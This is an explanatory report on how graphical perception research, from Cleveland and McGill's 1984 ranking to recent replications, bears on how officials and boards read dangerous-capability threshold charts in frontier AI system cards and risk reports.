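# Reading dangerous-capability thresholds from charts: what graphical perception research shows about frontier AI risk reports

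## What a threshold chart asks its reader to do

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid's computers. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, run these evaluations before release and often again afterwards. They publish the results in a system card and sometimes in a separate risk report. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its capabilities, risks and safeguards. Some charts in these documents compare a model's score with a reference level, which may be a line, a human expert's result or an earlier model's result.

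Graphical perception is the study of how accurately people read numbers from charts. In 1984 the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill ranked the visual judgements involved by accuracy, with position along a common scale first and shading and colour near the bottom. An official or board member has to do more than read a number from a chart to see that a model has become dangerous. Whether the ranking can help them depends on what the whole task involves.

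### Thresholds in words, benchmarks in numbers

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Most developers write theirs in words. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one at the point where a model gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to add expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's threshold appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the nonprofit evaluator METR. It concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

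None of these wordings includes a test score. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies, notes in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that every member's biological threshold depends on a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that each developer must judge how much help that word means.

Some companies do use numbers. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Anthropic includes numbers in its threshold for automated AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace the company's whole research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double the expected rate, plausibly because of automation. (If the baseline is a ninefold gain in effective scale each year, double the rate means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) each year.) But Anthropic's numbers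 describe a company's workforce and the pace of a whole field, which no single test measures.

An indicator benchmark is a score on one test that a developer treats as evidence about a capability threshold, such as the percentage of virology questions a model answers correctly. Google uses "early warning evaluations" to judge how near a model is to a critical level, and sets "alert thresholds" slightly before that level to catch a model that might reach it before the next full assessment. An alert threshold can draw on expert opinion as well as scores. When a model reaches one, Google examines the model more closely, and may move the alert threshold if it finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. A bar above an alert line therefore means that the model is due a closer look, and the line may be in a different place in the next chart.

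A high score doesn't settle the matter, partly because passing an easy test is weaker evidence than failing one. A model that fails basic biology questions probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon, but one that passes them may not be able to either. Anthropic (2026), explaining why it rewrote its policy, calls the result a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the same results don't make a strong case that the risk is high. The Frontier Model Forum also thinks a single evaluation is unlikely to show unequivocally that a model has crossed a biological threshold, and adds that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would. The difficulty extends beyond biology. In the update log for its policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not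 crossed a threshold for AI research, but conceded that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A laboratory trial shows that a benchmark can be a poor guide to the ability it stands for. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to work through tasks that model the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the internet, and the other half also had frontier models, which the researchers had picked for their performance on biology benchmarks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. A bar chart of that result would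 show one bar more than three times as tall as the other, but a reader could measure both bars perfectly and still have little idea how novices would do in a laboratory.

The trial doesn't establish that the models were harmless, though. Nine completions are too few to show much, and the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated a pooled 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models also date from mid-2025. Anthropic describes this as a general problem with such trials, because more powerful models are available by the time one finishes.

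### Who reads the charts, and what they decide

Only a few people inside a company may act on a risk report. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then pass the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight powers. The board and the trust must both approve the report when the case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the dangers other developers' models already pose. The trust can also demand an external review.

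Outside readers have different decisions to make. Google aims to inform government authorities if one of its models reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. An official who gets that notice has to decide whether to intervene or ask for more evidence. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR excerpts, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, so legislators and their staff can also read the documents and decide whether the law should require more. Many of these readers are non-specialist decision-makers, who must act on a risk report without training in AI evaluation.

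Policy readers also have little time to piece together technical detail. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy actors while building a tool for presenting test results. Every policy interviewee spoke of the need for clear takeaways for this reason. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) draws on research about communication between experts and lay people, and argues that highly technical output can leave decision-makers less sure what to do and that they often need a simple "gist" of value and risk.

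Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry about the opposite failure. Under time pressure, and with AI drafting more of the paperwork, a company can produce a coherent system card that no longer demonstrates that anyone understands the decision. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain, predict from, challenge and revise the case for safety, though they have not yet tried their tests on anyone. A line across a chart bears on both concerns. It gives readers a very quick takeaway, but it also makes it easy to mistake a benchmark for the threshold.

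### One score, four drawings

Suppose a model answers 62 of 100 virology questions correctly, and the developer has set an alert line at 70. To chart the score, the developer must choose an encoding, the visual property that represents the number. The reader must then recover the number through an elementary perceptual task, a single visual judgement of the mark.

A dot on a scale from 0 to 100 shows a value by its position. The reader judges how far along the scale the dot lies, and on a scale ten centimetres long the alert line is eight millimetres beyond it. A bar also shows the value by its length, so the reader can judge either the bar's length or the position of its end. In a pie chart, a slice covering 62% of the circle spans about 223 degrees, and the reader has to judge its angle or area. The alert level becomes a mark on the rim at 252 degrees.

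Shading is harder to work with. If white stands for 0 and black for 100, the score is a darkish grey and the alert level a slightly darker grey, with no line to show whether the score has reached it. The reader must match the shade to a legend and remember the value. *LegendBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models read legends, reviews studies of human readers in which a legend's design affected how much effort it took to look up a value and how accurately people did so.

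The Cleveland and McGill ranking is based on ratio judgements, in which people estimate what percentage one displayed value is of another. Readers can see that a dot lies to the left of a line without making that estimate, but they may find it hard to tell which of two greys is darker. So the ranking could matter a great deal for some threshold charts and hardly at all for others.

### Five reading tasks

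A reader may want several things from the same chart, and an encoding that suits one of them need not suit the rest.

- **Read a value.** What did the model score? In the example, 62. A printed number answers this without any drawing.
- **Judge above or below.** On which side of the threshold does the score lie? Here it lies below, and the reader can know this without knowing the score.
- **Judge the distance to the threshold.** How much room is left? Eight points sounds comfortable until one learns that, say, the previous model scored 50 and the next is due before the next assessment.
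- **Allow for uncertainty.** How far could the score move if the developer ran the test again, or ran it better?
- **Combine several tests.** What do the results on different dangerous-capability tests, taken together, imply about the model?

A dot can sit clearly below the alert line even when its margin of error includes the line. If the 100 questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the usual 95% interval around 62% extends 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 9.5 points, either way. It runs from 52.5% to 71.5%, which includes the alert line. Four times as many questions would halve the interval's width, and it would no longer reach the line. Error bars like these don't account for the possibility, which evaluators take seriously, that better prompting or tools would have drawn a higher score from the same model. Google tries to allow for this by testing with extra software and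 computing power, but the reader can't see from a dot how well that worked.

Readers need a rule for combining test results, and the chart seldom gives one. The Frontier Model Forum lists several abilities that bear on its biological threshold, including helping someone acquire materials, design a weapon and release it. One low score might be reassuring if an attacker needs all of these, but it might not be if the attacker can get some of the help elsewhere. The choice of summary statistic can also change a result substantially. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, graded 18 models on safety, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. When they replaced each model's average with its worst result on each test item, the scores fell by 14 to 37 points.

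A reader can manage all five tasks and still be wrong about the capability threshold. Suppose the next model scores 85 on the same virology test, well above the line even allowing for error. A reader who concludes that the model can help a novice build a weapon has read the chart correctly, but the test didn't measure that. Some scales have no plain meaning at all; *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) merges many benchmarks into one capability scale and says it is unclear what a score of 3 means. When Emmerson and colleagues surveyed people about their dashboard, 20 of 21 participants felt they understood what the score represented, but only 10 felt they understood what it did not represent. The sample is tiny, and participants rated their own understanding, perhaps too generously. Still, the gap is in the direction one would expect if decoding a chart is easier than knowing what its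 scores mean.

### The missing experiment

An obvious way to study this is to show officials or board members the same evaluation results in several encodings and score what they conclude about a threshold. We found no such experiment while planning this report or in a later search of preprints from 2025 onwards and the wider web. That search was brief, so one may exist, particularly inside a company or a government.

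The closest studies do not test whether readers can judge a threshold from a chart. Emmerson and colleagues let people explore a dashboard freely but did not check whether they read it correctly. *RiskRAG* (2025) found that people who used AI at work at least several times a week preferred a new format for AI risk reports to ordinary model cards. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) came closer to a real decision by having people write emails to regulators before and after using either a new visualisation or a standard dashboard, but it covered uses of facial recognition and gave people no threshold to judge. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) cites work in which a redesigned confusion matrix, a table of a classifier's right and wrong answers, significantly improved non-experts' comprehension. This is evidence that presentation can matter for AI results, though that work tested a different display and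 question. Reuel and colleagues plan systematic usability tests.

In a direct experiment, researchers could mark readers' answers about whether a score lies above a line, but they often couldn't mark answers about whether the model has reached a capability threshold, because even the people who built the model may not agree on that. The fairest test might be whether readers place the score correctly without drawing a conclusion it can't support.

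The remaining evidence comes from neighbouring fields. Experiments on graphical perception measure how accurately people decode each encoding, usually without a threshold or a decision in view. Research in medicine, climate and risk management includes tasks much closer to the ones above, such as judging a test result against a normal range, but with other readers and other stakes. Studies of officials involve the relevant readers, but mostly use different kinds of chart. Applying any of these findings to frontier AI reports is an inference, and its strength depends on how similar the two settings are. Judging a dot against a line is much the same visual task whether the dot represents cholesterol or performance on virology questions, so those results should carry over fairly well. The analogy is much weaker for what readers conclude about danger, because that depends on what the line means.

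## The original experiments and what they measured

In *Graphical Perception*, Cleveland and McGill (1984) tried to find a firmer basis for chart design, which in the early 1980s relied largely on intuition and rule of thumb. They listed ten elementary perceptual tasks that readers use to get numbers out of charts and ranked them by predicted accuracy. Their two experiments compared only three of these tasks, and neither tested how well people judge a value against a threshold. According to *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), their ranking helped set the pattern for four decades of research and largely held when Heer and Bostock repeated the work online.

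### The ranking and the reasons for it

One task is more accurate than another if people's answers come closer to the numbers in the data. Cleveland and McGill put their ten tasks into six ranks, from most to least accurate:

1. Position along a common scale
2. Position along identical scales that are not aligned
3. Length, direction and angle
4. Area
5. Volume and curvature
6. Shading and colour saturation

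Tasks share a rank where the two statisticians didn't have enough information to order them. Readers perform the first task when they compare bars on the same baseline. They perform the second when they compare a bar in one panel with a bar in the panel below, as in a system card that gives each test its own panel with its own axis from 0 to 100.

Part of the order came from psychophysics, the study of how perceived size depends on physical size. Under Stevens's power law, p = k × a^α, where a is the actual magnitude, p is the perceived one, and k and α are constants. If α is 1, a bar half as long as another also looks half as long. A review of many experiments had found that α is close to 1 for length, smaller for area and smaller still for volume. If α were 0.8 for area, a circle with half the area of another would look about 57% as large, because 0.5^0.8 ≈ 0.57. Cleveland and McGill conceded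 that such a bias need not make people less accurate overall, but they thought its cause would probably produce other errors too.

They placed position on nonaligned scales above length because of Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference people can detect is proportional to the size of what they are looking at. Two separate bars, 90 and 93 millimetres long, differ by about 3%, which is hard to see. If each bar sits inside a 100-millimetre frame, the empty parts are 10 and 7 millimetres long. The second is 30% shorter than the first, which is easy to see. For the same reason, if two models score 90% and 93% on a test, the difference would be easier to see on a chart that shows the rest of the scale.

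Cleveland and McGill saw charts as a way to show patterns rather than exact numbers, which a table delivers better. Their premise was that people see patterns more reliably in encodings that they judge more accurately. They supported this with redrawn examples, such as a pie chart whose five slices are hard to order by size until the same values are plotted as dots on a scale. Neither experiment tested the premise, but a developer relies on it when using the ranking to help officials reach the right conclusion.

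### Bars, stacks and pies

In the position-length experiment, 55 people each judged 50 printed bar charts. Some charts had separate bars on a shared baseline, which readers could compare by position. Others had stacked bars, whose bottom segments also share a baseline, but readers have to compare segments further up by length. Dots marked two bars or segments in each chart. Participants wrote down which was smaller, then estimated what percentage it was of the larger. The charts showed ten pairs of values, with true percentages from 17.8 to 82.5, in five arrangements each. Three arrangements required judgements of position and two required judgements of length.

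The position-angle experiment had 54 participants, most of whom also took part in the other experiment. They saw ten sets of five numbers, each drawn once as a pie chart and once as a bar chart. The answer sheet identified the largest slice or bar, and participants estimated each of the other four as a percentage of it, making 80 estimates per person.

In both experiments people worked at their own pace, but the instructions asked for "a quick visual judgment" and forbade measuring, even mentally. Cleveland and McGill also left tick marks and labels off the axes except at the ends, to keep people from reading off two values and dividing one by the other. The experiments therefore isolate visual judgment, whereas readers of real risk reports can usually also use tick marks, and often printed scores.

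### How large the errors were

The researchers scored each estimate with this formula:

log2(|judged percentage − true percentage| + 1/8)

If the true value is 60 and someone answers 64, the error is 4 points and the score is log2(4.125), or about 2.04. An answer of 61 scores log2(1.125), or about 0.17. The score rises by one each time the error roughly doubles. Adding an eighth to the error keeps very small errors from distorting the scale and gives a perfect answer a score of −3, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. For each judgement, Cleveland and McGill averaged the middle half of the participants' scores to keep a few wild answers from skewing the result, and then averaged across the judgements of each type.

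Errors for length were between 1.4 and 2.5 times as large as errors for position. (The paper also describes them as 40% to 250% larger, but a factor of 2.5 is 150% larger.) Errors for angle were 1.96 times as large as errors for position, with a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 2.2. The pie chart did better than the bar chart for only 3 of the 40 percentages.

The errors behind these ratios were mostly small. The average scores correspond to errors of about 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for position and 5 to 6.5 for length. In the pie-chart experiment, the errors were about 2 points for position and 4 for angle. The model that scored 62 against an alert line at 70 reached 88.6% of the alert level. A reader who misjudged that percentage by 6.5 points would put the score at about 57 or 67, which is still below the line.

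Large errors are more worrying. About 10% of length judgements were wrong by more than 16 points, against about 2% of position judgements. In the other experiment, the rates were about 9% for angle and 1% for position. People also tended to underestimate when they judged lengths and angles. For the hardest length judgement, which compared two segments of the same stack, the average bias was about 4.5 points. Readers who made the same mistake with a score about halfway to a threshold would think the model had further to go than it did.

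Before each estimate in Cleveland and McGill's position-length experiment, people had to say which of the two marked values was smaller. Cleveland and McGill mention this task only in passing, but it is the part of the experiment closest to an above-or-below judgement. People made only four mistakes in more than 2,500 choices, even though many of the charts required the less accurate length judgements. This suggests that a reader can be poor at estimating ratios and still see which side of a line a value is on. But the choices were easy, because the smaller value was never more than 82.5% of the larger. Every pair was further apart, in relative terms, than a score of 62 and a threshold of 70. The experiment therefore can't show which encodings work when a score is close to the threshold, where a mistake is most likely.

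The distance between bars also seemed to affect accuracy. In the three position arrangements, the marked bars were 0, 2.8 and 5.6 centimetres apart horizontally. Errors were smallest when the bars were adjacent, although errors at the two wider gaps didn't differ significantly from each other. Cleveland and McGill suggested treating position as a range of tasks that get harder as the gap widens. By that reasoning, a threshold line should run across the whole chart so that it passes next to every bar. A human expert's score in a separate bar at the far end would be harder to compare with the rest.

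### Six judgements in one experiment

A third experiment covered more of the ranking. *Graphical Perception and Graphical Methods for Analyzing Scientific Data* (Cleveland and McGill, 1985) gave its main results, and *An experiment in graphical perception*, which Cleveland and McGill submitted in January 1986, described it in full. They compared position on a common scale, position on nonaligned scales, length, angle, slope and area. They tested area twice, with circles and with irregular blobs.

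The 127 participants were 24 high-school students, 60 college students and 43 professionals with technical training. Each sheet of paper had a standard object in the upper left and three others to judge as percentages of it. Each participant made 210 judgements over 70 sheets, and the true values ranged from 17.5% to 87.5%. The sheets showed little besides these objects, to keep the surroundings from affecting the answers.

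Both kinds of position came first, followed by length, then angle and slope together, and finally area. This time the researchers averaged the absolute errors between the 50th and 95th percentiles for each object, in percentage points, so the figures cover the worse half of the answers, excluding the largest 5% of errors. These figures can't be compared directly with the logarithmic scores from 1984, but when Cleveland and McGill reanalysed the first two experiments in a similar way, the order was consistent.

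Distance had less effect than the first experiment had suggested. The objects were 65, 130 or 195 millimetres from the standard. Errors were higher at the greatest distance for all seven kinds of object, but the increase was large only for circles and blobs, where it was about 2.6 points. Errors for circles and blobs also grew as the session went on, presumably because those judgements were the hardest. So a chart that shows scores as bubbles, with a reference bubble off to one side, would require readers to make the judgement that was least accurate in the experiment and most affected by distance.

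Errors were also usually largest when the smaller value was about 60% of the larger, and fell towards either end of the range of ratios. This is mildly encouraging for threshold charts, because people should judge ratios more accurately as a score nears the line. But when the gap is small, even a small error can put a score on the wrong side, and these results don't show how often that would happen.

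### Which ranks they measured

The third experiment also weakened the case for the top of the ranking, which put position on a common scale above position on nonaligned scales. Participants judged the two with nearly identical accuracy. Cleveland and McGill noted that people had judged common-scale position much better in the first two experiments, and wondered whether mixing it with so many harder judgements had made participants less accurate. They kept the ranking but called for more experiments.

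Their 1985 version has seven ranks. It separates length from angle, leaves out curvature, and adds colour hue at the bottom. They called the ordering a "tentative working hypothesis" and said that parts of it, shown in the table, were conjecture unsupported by controlled experiments.

| Elementary perceptual task | 1984 rank | 1985 rank | Evidence for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, common scale | 1 | 1 | All three experiments |
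| Position, nonaligned scales | 2 | 2 | Third experiment, nearly tied with common scale; Weber's law |
| Length | 3 | 3 | First and third experiments |
| Angle | 3 | 4 | Second and third experiments |
| Direction or slope | 3 | 4 | Third experiment, for lines neither nearly flat nor nearly vertical |
| Area | 4 | 5 | Third experiment; power law |
| Volume | 5 | 6 | Power law and earlier experiments by others |
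| Curvature | 5 | Not listed | No accuracy experiment |
| Shading | 6 | 6 | No accuracy experiment; an example map |
| Colour saturation | 6 | 6 | No accuracy experiment |
| Colour hue | Not listed | 7 | No accuracy experiment |

The earlier evidence on volume includes a 1932 experiment by Croxton and Stein, in which people judged lengths more accurately than areas and areas more accurately than volumes. These papers contain no comparable evidence on colour. None of the three experiments included a coloured or shaded scale, and the 1984 paper doesn't illustrate colour saturation because colour printing was expensive. *A Color-Caused Optical Illusion on a Statistical Graph* (Cleveland and McGill, 1983) describes the pair's one earlier experiment on colour, which found that colour could cause an optical illusion on a statistical map. That result is a reason to be careful with colour, but the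 experiment didn't measure how accurately people read values from it.

The 1984 paper relies on an example to assess shading. In a map of murder rates by US state, the New England states seem to form a strong cluster and the states of the Deep South don't, although the rates vary by a similar amount within each group. Cleveland and McGill thought readers were more sensitive to differences at one end of the grey scale than at the other. They accepted demonstrations like this without an experiment when the effect looked strong enough to them. The example is fair evidence that shading can mislead, but it can't show that shading is less accurate than volume, for example, or by how much.

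Other researchers have since measured colour. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (2026) found that people judged spatial encodings more accurately than colour, but attributed part of the advantage to the edges and scales that spatial encodings give readers for comparison. The ranking applies to colour only as a way of showing quantities. In 1984 the pair left hue out because colours have no single obvious order from small to large, and suggested that hue might be better for showing categories. Colour's bottom rank is therefore no reason to avoid, for instance, colouring every score above an alert line red.

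### What the experiments left out

Cleveland and McGill wrote that their theory covers only "a small but important piece" of what happens when people read a graph. A year later they added that they had studied what the eye takes in without apparent effort, as opposed to cognitive tasks such as reading a scale. They also said that they thought it plausible that their laboratory results would hold for people reading graphs in ordinary life, but that they had no proof.

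None of the charts had a threshold line, and participants had to estimate ratios, which a safety official rarely needs. The distance to a threshold is normally a difference, such as eight points, which a reader can find from the axis. The best chart can also depend on the question. *An Information-Processing Analysis of Graph Perception* (1987) found that pie charts did as well as simple bar charts when people estimated a share of the whole, and a test score out of 100 is a share of this kind.

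Every value shown in the experiments was also exact. Cleveland and McGill put 95% confidence intervals on the charts of their own results, and in 1985 they recommended error bars with an inner 50% interval and an outer 95% one, but they reported no test of how well people read error bars. Participants didn't have to combine several values into one conclusion either, and even when a pie had five slices, they compared two at a time.

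The ranking also assumes that readers can find the right quantity to judge, but Cleveland and McGill gave examples where they can't. When a chart shows two curves, people tend to see the shortest distance between them instead of the vertical gap. In William Playfair's eighteenth-century chart of England's trade with the East Indies, a sharp peak in the trade deficit around 1760 goes almost unnoticed until someone plots the deficit by itself. Cleveland and McGill found a similar problem with slopes. On a graph of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii, the level seems to rise at a constant rate from 1967 to 1980, but a graph of the yearly increases shows that the rate roughly doubled. They advised plotting the difference or the rate directly if that is what readers need. If the same holds for AI evaluations, a developer that wants readers to see how fast a model family is approaching a threshold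 should plot each model's remaining gap as well as its score.

The charts labelled their bars with letters, and mistakes had no consequences. A board member looking at a virology score has a reason to look harder, and perhaps also a reason to hope for a particular answer. These experiments can't show how either affects the way someone reads a chart.

No officials or board members took part in the experiments, but officials would probably do much the same on these tasks. One of the two groups in 1984 consisted of women, "mostly housewives", without much technical experience, and they were as accurate as the people in technical jobs. The students in the third experiment did about as well as the professionals. Cleveland and McGill weren't surprised by the similar results, because people constantly make such visual judgements in everyday life.

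## Replications, revised rankings and the case against ranking

Cleveland and McGill turned their ranking into a rule that charts should use elementary perceptual tasks as high in the ordering as possible. Researchers have since tested the ordering on online workers and students, and with new kinds of chart. For ratio judgements, the top of the ordering has held up fairly well, although the differences are often small and some of the lower ranks have moved. The rule is harder to defend, because the order changes when people do something other than estimate ratios, and officials looking at a threshold chart usually aren't estimating ratios.

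### Repeating the ratio judgements

Nobody seems to have repeated the 1984 experiments exactly. In *You Can't Publish Replication Studies (and How to Anyways)*, Quadri and Rosen (2019) searched the main visualisation journals and conferences. They described eight papers that replicated part of the work under changed conditions, but found no strict replication. They attributed this to reviewers' reluctance to accept a study that only confirms an old result. Agreement between studies with different set-ups is reassuring, but when two disagree, it is hard to tell which change caused the difference.

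Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, came closest to repeating the position-length experiment. They were testing whether perception experiments would work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They redrew the experiment's five arrangements of bars and added pie charts and bubble charts, with ten charts of each type. Fifty people judged each chart, for five cents a judgement.

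The five original arrangements had the same order of accuracy as in 1984. People judged length somewhat better than the original participants had, but still clearly worse than position. Bubbles, which readers compare by area, ranked last of the seven. People judged pie charts no less accurately than length. This result fits the 1984 ranking, where angle and length share a rank, better than the 1985 revision, which puts length ahead.

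*The Risks of Ranking* (Davis, Pu and colleagues, 2022) reports similar results from a much larger dataset. Its 109 online participants made 1,200 ratio judgements each, or 130,800 in all. Each person judged 20 different true percentages 15 times each on bar, pie, stacked bar and bubble charts. Bars were again the most accurate, by about two percentage points. The other three were so close that Davis and colleagues doubted whether anyone should strongly prefer one of them as second best. They also recommended giving errors in percentage points instead of on a logarithmic scale, so that designers can see whether a difference is large enough to matter. The two-point advantage for bars is small, amounting to 1.4 points of score if a reader is judging a score as a percentage of an alert line at 70.

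Details that the ranking ignores can also affect how accurately people read a chart. In 2014 Talbot and colleagues ran four experiments on bar charts to find out why some comparisons go wrong. According to Quadri and Rosen's summary, accuracy was affected by the bars between the two being compared and by the inconsistent placement of the dots that marked the bars in the original charts. Cleveland and McGill had pointed to the distance between the two bars, but Talbot's results suggest that the bars in between are part of the problem. That adds to the case for drawing a human expert's score as a line across the chart.

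### Single marks without axes

Readers of a chart can compare a mark with axes, edges and neighbouring marks, so an experiment on whole charts can't isolate the effect of the encoding. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, published in August 2026, Soohyun Lee and colleagues removed nearly all of these aids. They showed 105 online participants a single mark, such as a line, a filled square or a patch of colour, in a square frame and asked where its value lay between the minimum and the maximum. Each person saw an encoding's full range before answering twice for it.

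The table shows the average scores converted back into points on a scale from 0 to 100. Random answers, converted the same way, would give an error of about 27 points. The last column comes from a separate task, in which participants had a tenth of a second to spot one odd mark among 20.

| Encoding | 1985 rank | Typical error without axes | Spotting an odd mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of one mark on a line | 1 | Just under 9 | Strong |
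| Tilt | 4 | 9 | Moderate |
| Length | 3 | 11 | Moderate |
| Curvature | Not listed | 12 | Moderate |
| Colour saturation | 6 | 15 | Weak |
| Area | 5 | 19 | Best |
| Luminance (shading) | 6 | 21 | Weak |
| Hue | 7 | Not tested | Close behind area |

Position still ranks first, but tilt matches it to within the margin the researchers set in advance. They think pie charts do worse because the slices also differ in area and arc length, which distract readers from the angle. In support of this, they found that judgements of tilt were barely better than guessing when the size of the mark varied along with its tilt.

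The bottom of the table is also out of order, with saturation ahead of area. These figures add some of the evidence on colour that the 1980s experiments lacked, and suggest that people read values from colour poorly. They don't settle the order of the lowest ranks, partly because participants used their own uncalibrated screens and had to remember the colour scale.

Participants' estimates of area rose roughly as the value to the power 0.42, so a square with half the maximum area looked about 75% as large as the maximum (0.5^0.42 ≈ 0.75). A reader could mistake a score of 50 for one above an alert line at 70. The exponent is close to 0.5, as expected if people judge a square by the length of its side. Heer and Bostock had found a hint of the same habit when 24 people per chart compared rectangles of different shapes. People were least accurate when both shapes were squares, perhaps because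 comparing sides is most misleading in that case. If the developer also drew the alert level as a square, the reader would overestimate both but could still see which was larger.

One task in the experiment by Lee and colleagues resembled judging the distance to a threshold. Participants saw a mark on each of two parallel lines and estimated the difference between their positions. They did worse at this than at placing one mark, and worse still when the lines began at different points. Cleveland and McGill's third experiment had found almost no difference between aligned and nonaligned scales, so this result strengthens the case for putting the score and the threshold on one axis. It also suggests that a developer who wants readers to know the size of the gap should print the number.

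### Readers who differ from the average

All these rankings describe an average reader. Davis and colleagues collected many judgements from each person to estimate how accurate each individual was with each chart. One participant was good with every chart. Another did very badly with stacked bars, while a third was better with stacked bars than with ordinary ones and very poor with bubbles.

From these data they estimated that only about 22% of people share the whole average ordering of bar, pie, stacked bar and bubble. That is still far more than chance would give, since four charts can fall into 24 different orders, and no other order was as common. Pie, stacked bar and bubble were also nearly tied on average, so small differences between people can reorder them. First place varies less, since 75% to 80% of people would do best with bars.

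The standard deviation between people's average errors was around two points, about the same as the gap between bar charts and pie charts. People who were accurate with one chart also tended to be accurate with the others, with correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. On a board of ten, then, perhaps two members would do slightly better with something other than a bar chart, but a member who reads bar charts badly would probably read the alternatives badly too. This extrapolates from online workers, and nobody has measured the spread among board members.

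Averages also hide the worst answers. When one value was half the other, 98% of answers fell between 15% and 85%, and about 1.5% of all errors were larger than 35 points. Cleveland and McGill averaged only the middle half of the answers, which leaves out these large errors, even though they may be the ones that matter for a safety decision.

Some of the ordinary error comes from rounding. About 70% of the answers were multiples of five, and when the true value was 60%, more people answered 55 than 56 through 59 combined. Rounding to the nearest five can introduce an error of up to 2.5 points, which is more than the average advantage of bars over pies. Readers who round would be helped by a printed score but not by a better encoding.

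Quadri and Rosen include two experiments that adapted the 1984 task to test whether social information and emotion affect how people read charts. Information about other people's answers significantly changed participants' judgements in one experiment, and their emotional state did so in the other. A board that discusses a chart might therefore read it differently than its members would separately.

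### When the task changes

The online repeat also included a task close to an above-or-below judgement. Before participants estimated the percentage, Heer and Bostock asked them which of the two marked values was smaller, mainly to check that they were paying attention. Only 14 of 3,481 answers (0.4%) were wrong, even though the charts included pies and bubbles. The pairs of values matched those used in 1984 as closely as possible, so the differences were again easy to see. The ranking may be a poor guide to harder comparisons. Davis and colleagues cite work by Hollands and Spence in which the original ranking did not necessarily explain how well people picked the larger of two quantities.

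Lee and colleagues tested smaller differences by showing pairs of marks that differed by at most 10% and asking whether they were the same. A score of 62 and an alert line at 70 are slightly further apart than that. For small values, people noticed differences in area and length best and differences in luminance and tilt worst. Near the top of the scale, they noticed differences in luminance best, because people are good at telling white from almost white. Whether readers can distinguish two shades therefore depends on the shades, and area can be good for noticing that two values differ even though it is poor for estimating them. The researchers didn't test position, assuming it would work like length in a side-by-side comparison, but threshold charts need evidence about position. They also never asked participants which mark was higher.

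The ranking changes again when people have to reproduce marks from memory. In *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, McColeman, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed 49 students two, four or eight marks for three-quarters of a second. After a quarter-second blank screen, the students redrew the marks with a mouse in another part of the screen. Twenty-seven students saw bars, lines and shades of grey, while the other 22 saw bars without a common baseline, bubbles and tilted segments. They gave 28,602 responses in total.

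The Cleveland and McGill ranking did not hold even with two marks, and the new order depended on the number of marks and on how the researchers measured performance. For instance, students reproduced bubbles fairly consistently, but with more bias than when they reproduced bars. Line charts did badly, although they use position as bar charts do.

The number of marks mattered roughly ten times as much as the encoding. The researchers estimated a 92% chance that an average participant would be less biased with two marks than with eight, and a 99% chance that they would be more consistent. Single answers were much noisier, so the chance that any one answer would have a smaller error with two marks than with eight was only 71%. Every encoding was worse with eight marks than with four, as expected given the limits of visual memory. Students also remembered small values as larger than they were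 and large values as considerably smaller.

It's hard to know how much of the new order came from the redrawing. Students had to drag every mark upwards from zero, which may have led them to draw some values too low. Moving a mouse up and down is also a more natural way to change a bar's height than to change an angle. McColeman and colleagues accept that these choices probably affected the results, and think it is too early to derive firm guidelines for designers.

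Readers hardly need memory when a score and its threshold appear side by side, but they rely on it when they compare this year's system card with last year's or turn a page between two charts. If these findings apply in those cases, readers may recall a high score as lower than it was. Reprinting the earlier score next to the new one would avoid the problem, whichever visual encoding the charts use.

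Other changes of task favour encodings near the bottom of the ranking. Simkin and Hastie's 1987 study, *An Information-Processing Analysis of Graph Perception*, found that pie charts did as well as bars when people estimated shares of a whole instead of comparing parts. *Assessing Effects of Task and Data Distribution* (Kim and Heer, 2018) compared 12 ways of drawing data with one category and two quantities for each item, varying the task, the number of items and how the values were spread. According to the review by McColeman and colleagues, position was fast and accurate for reading one value or comparing two, but colour did equally well for comparing averages. In an earlier experiment covered by the same review, a colour scale gave the best results for judging averages and spread, while position was better for finding the highest and lowest values.

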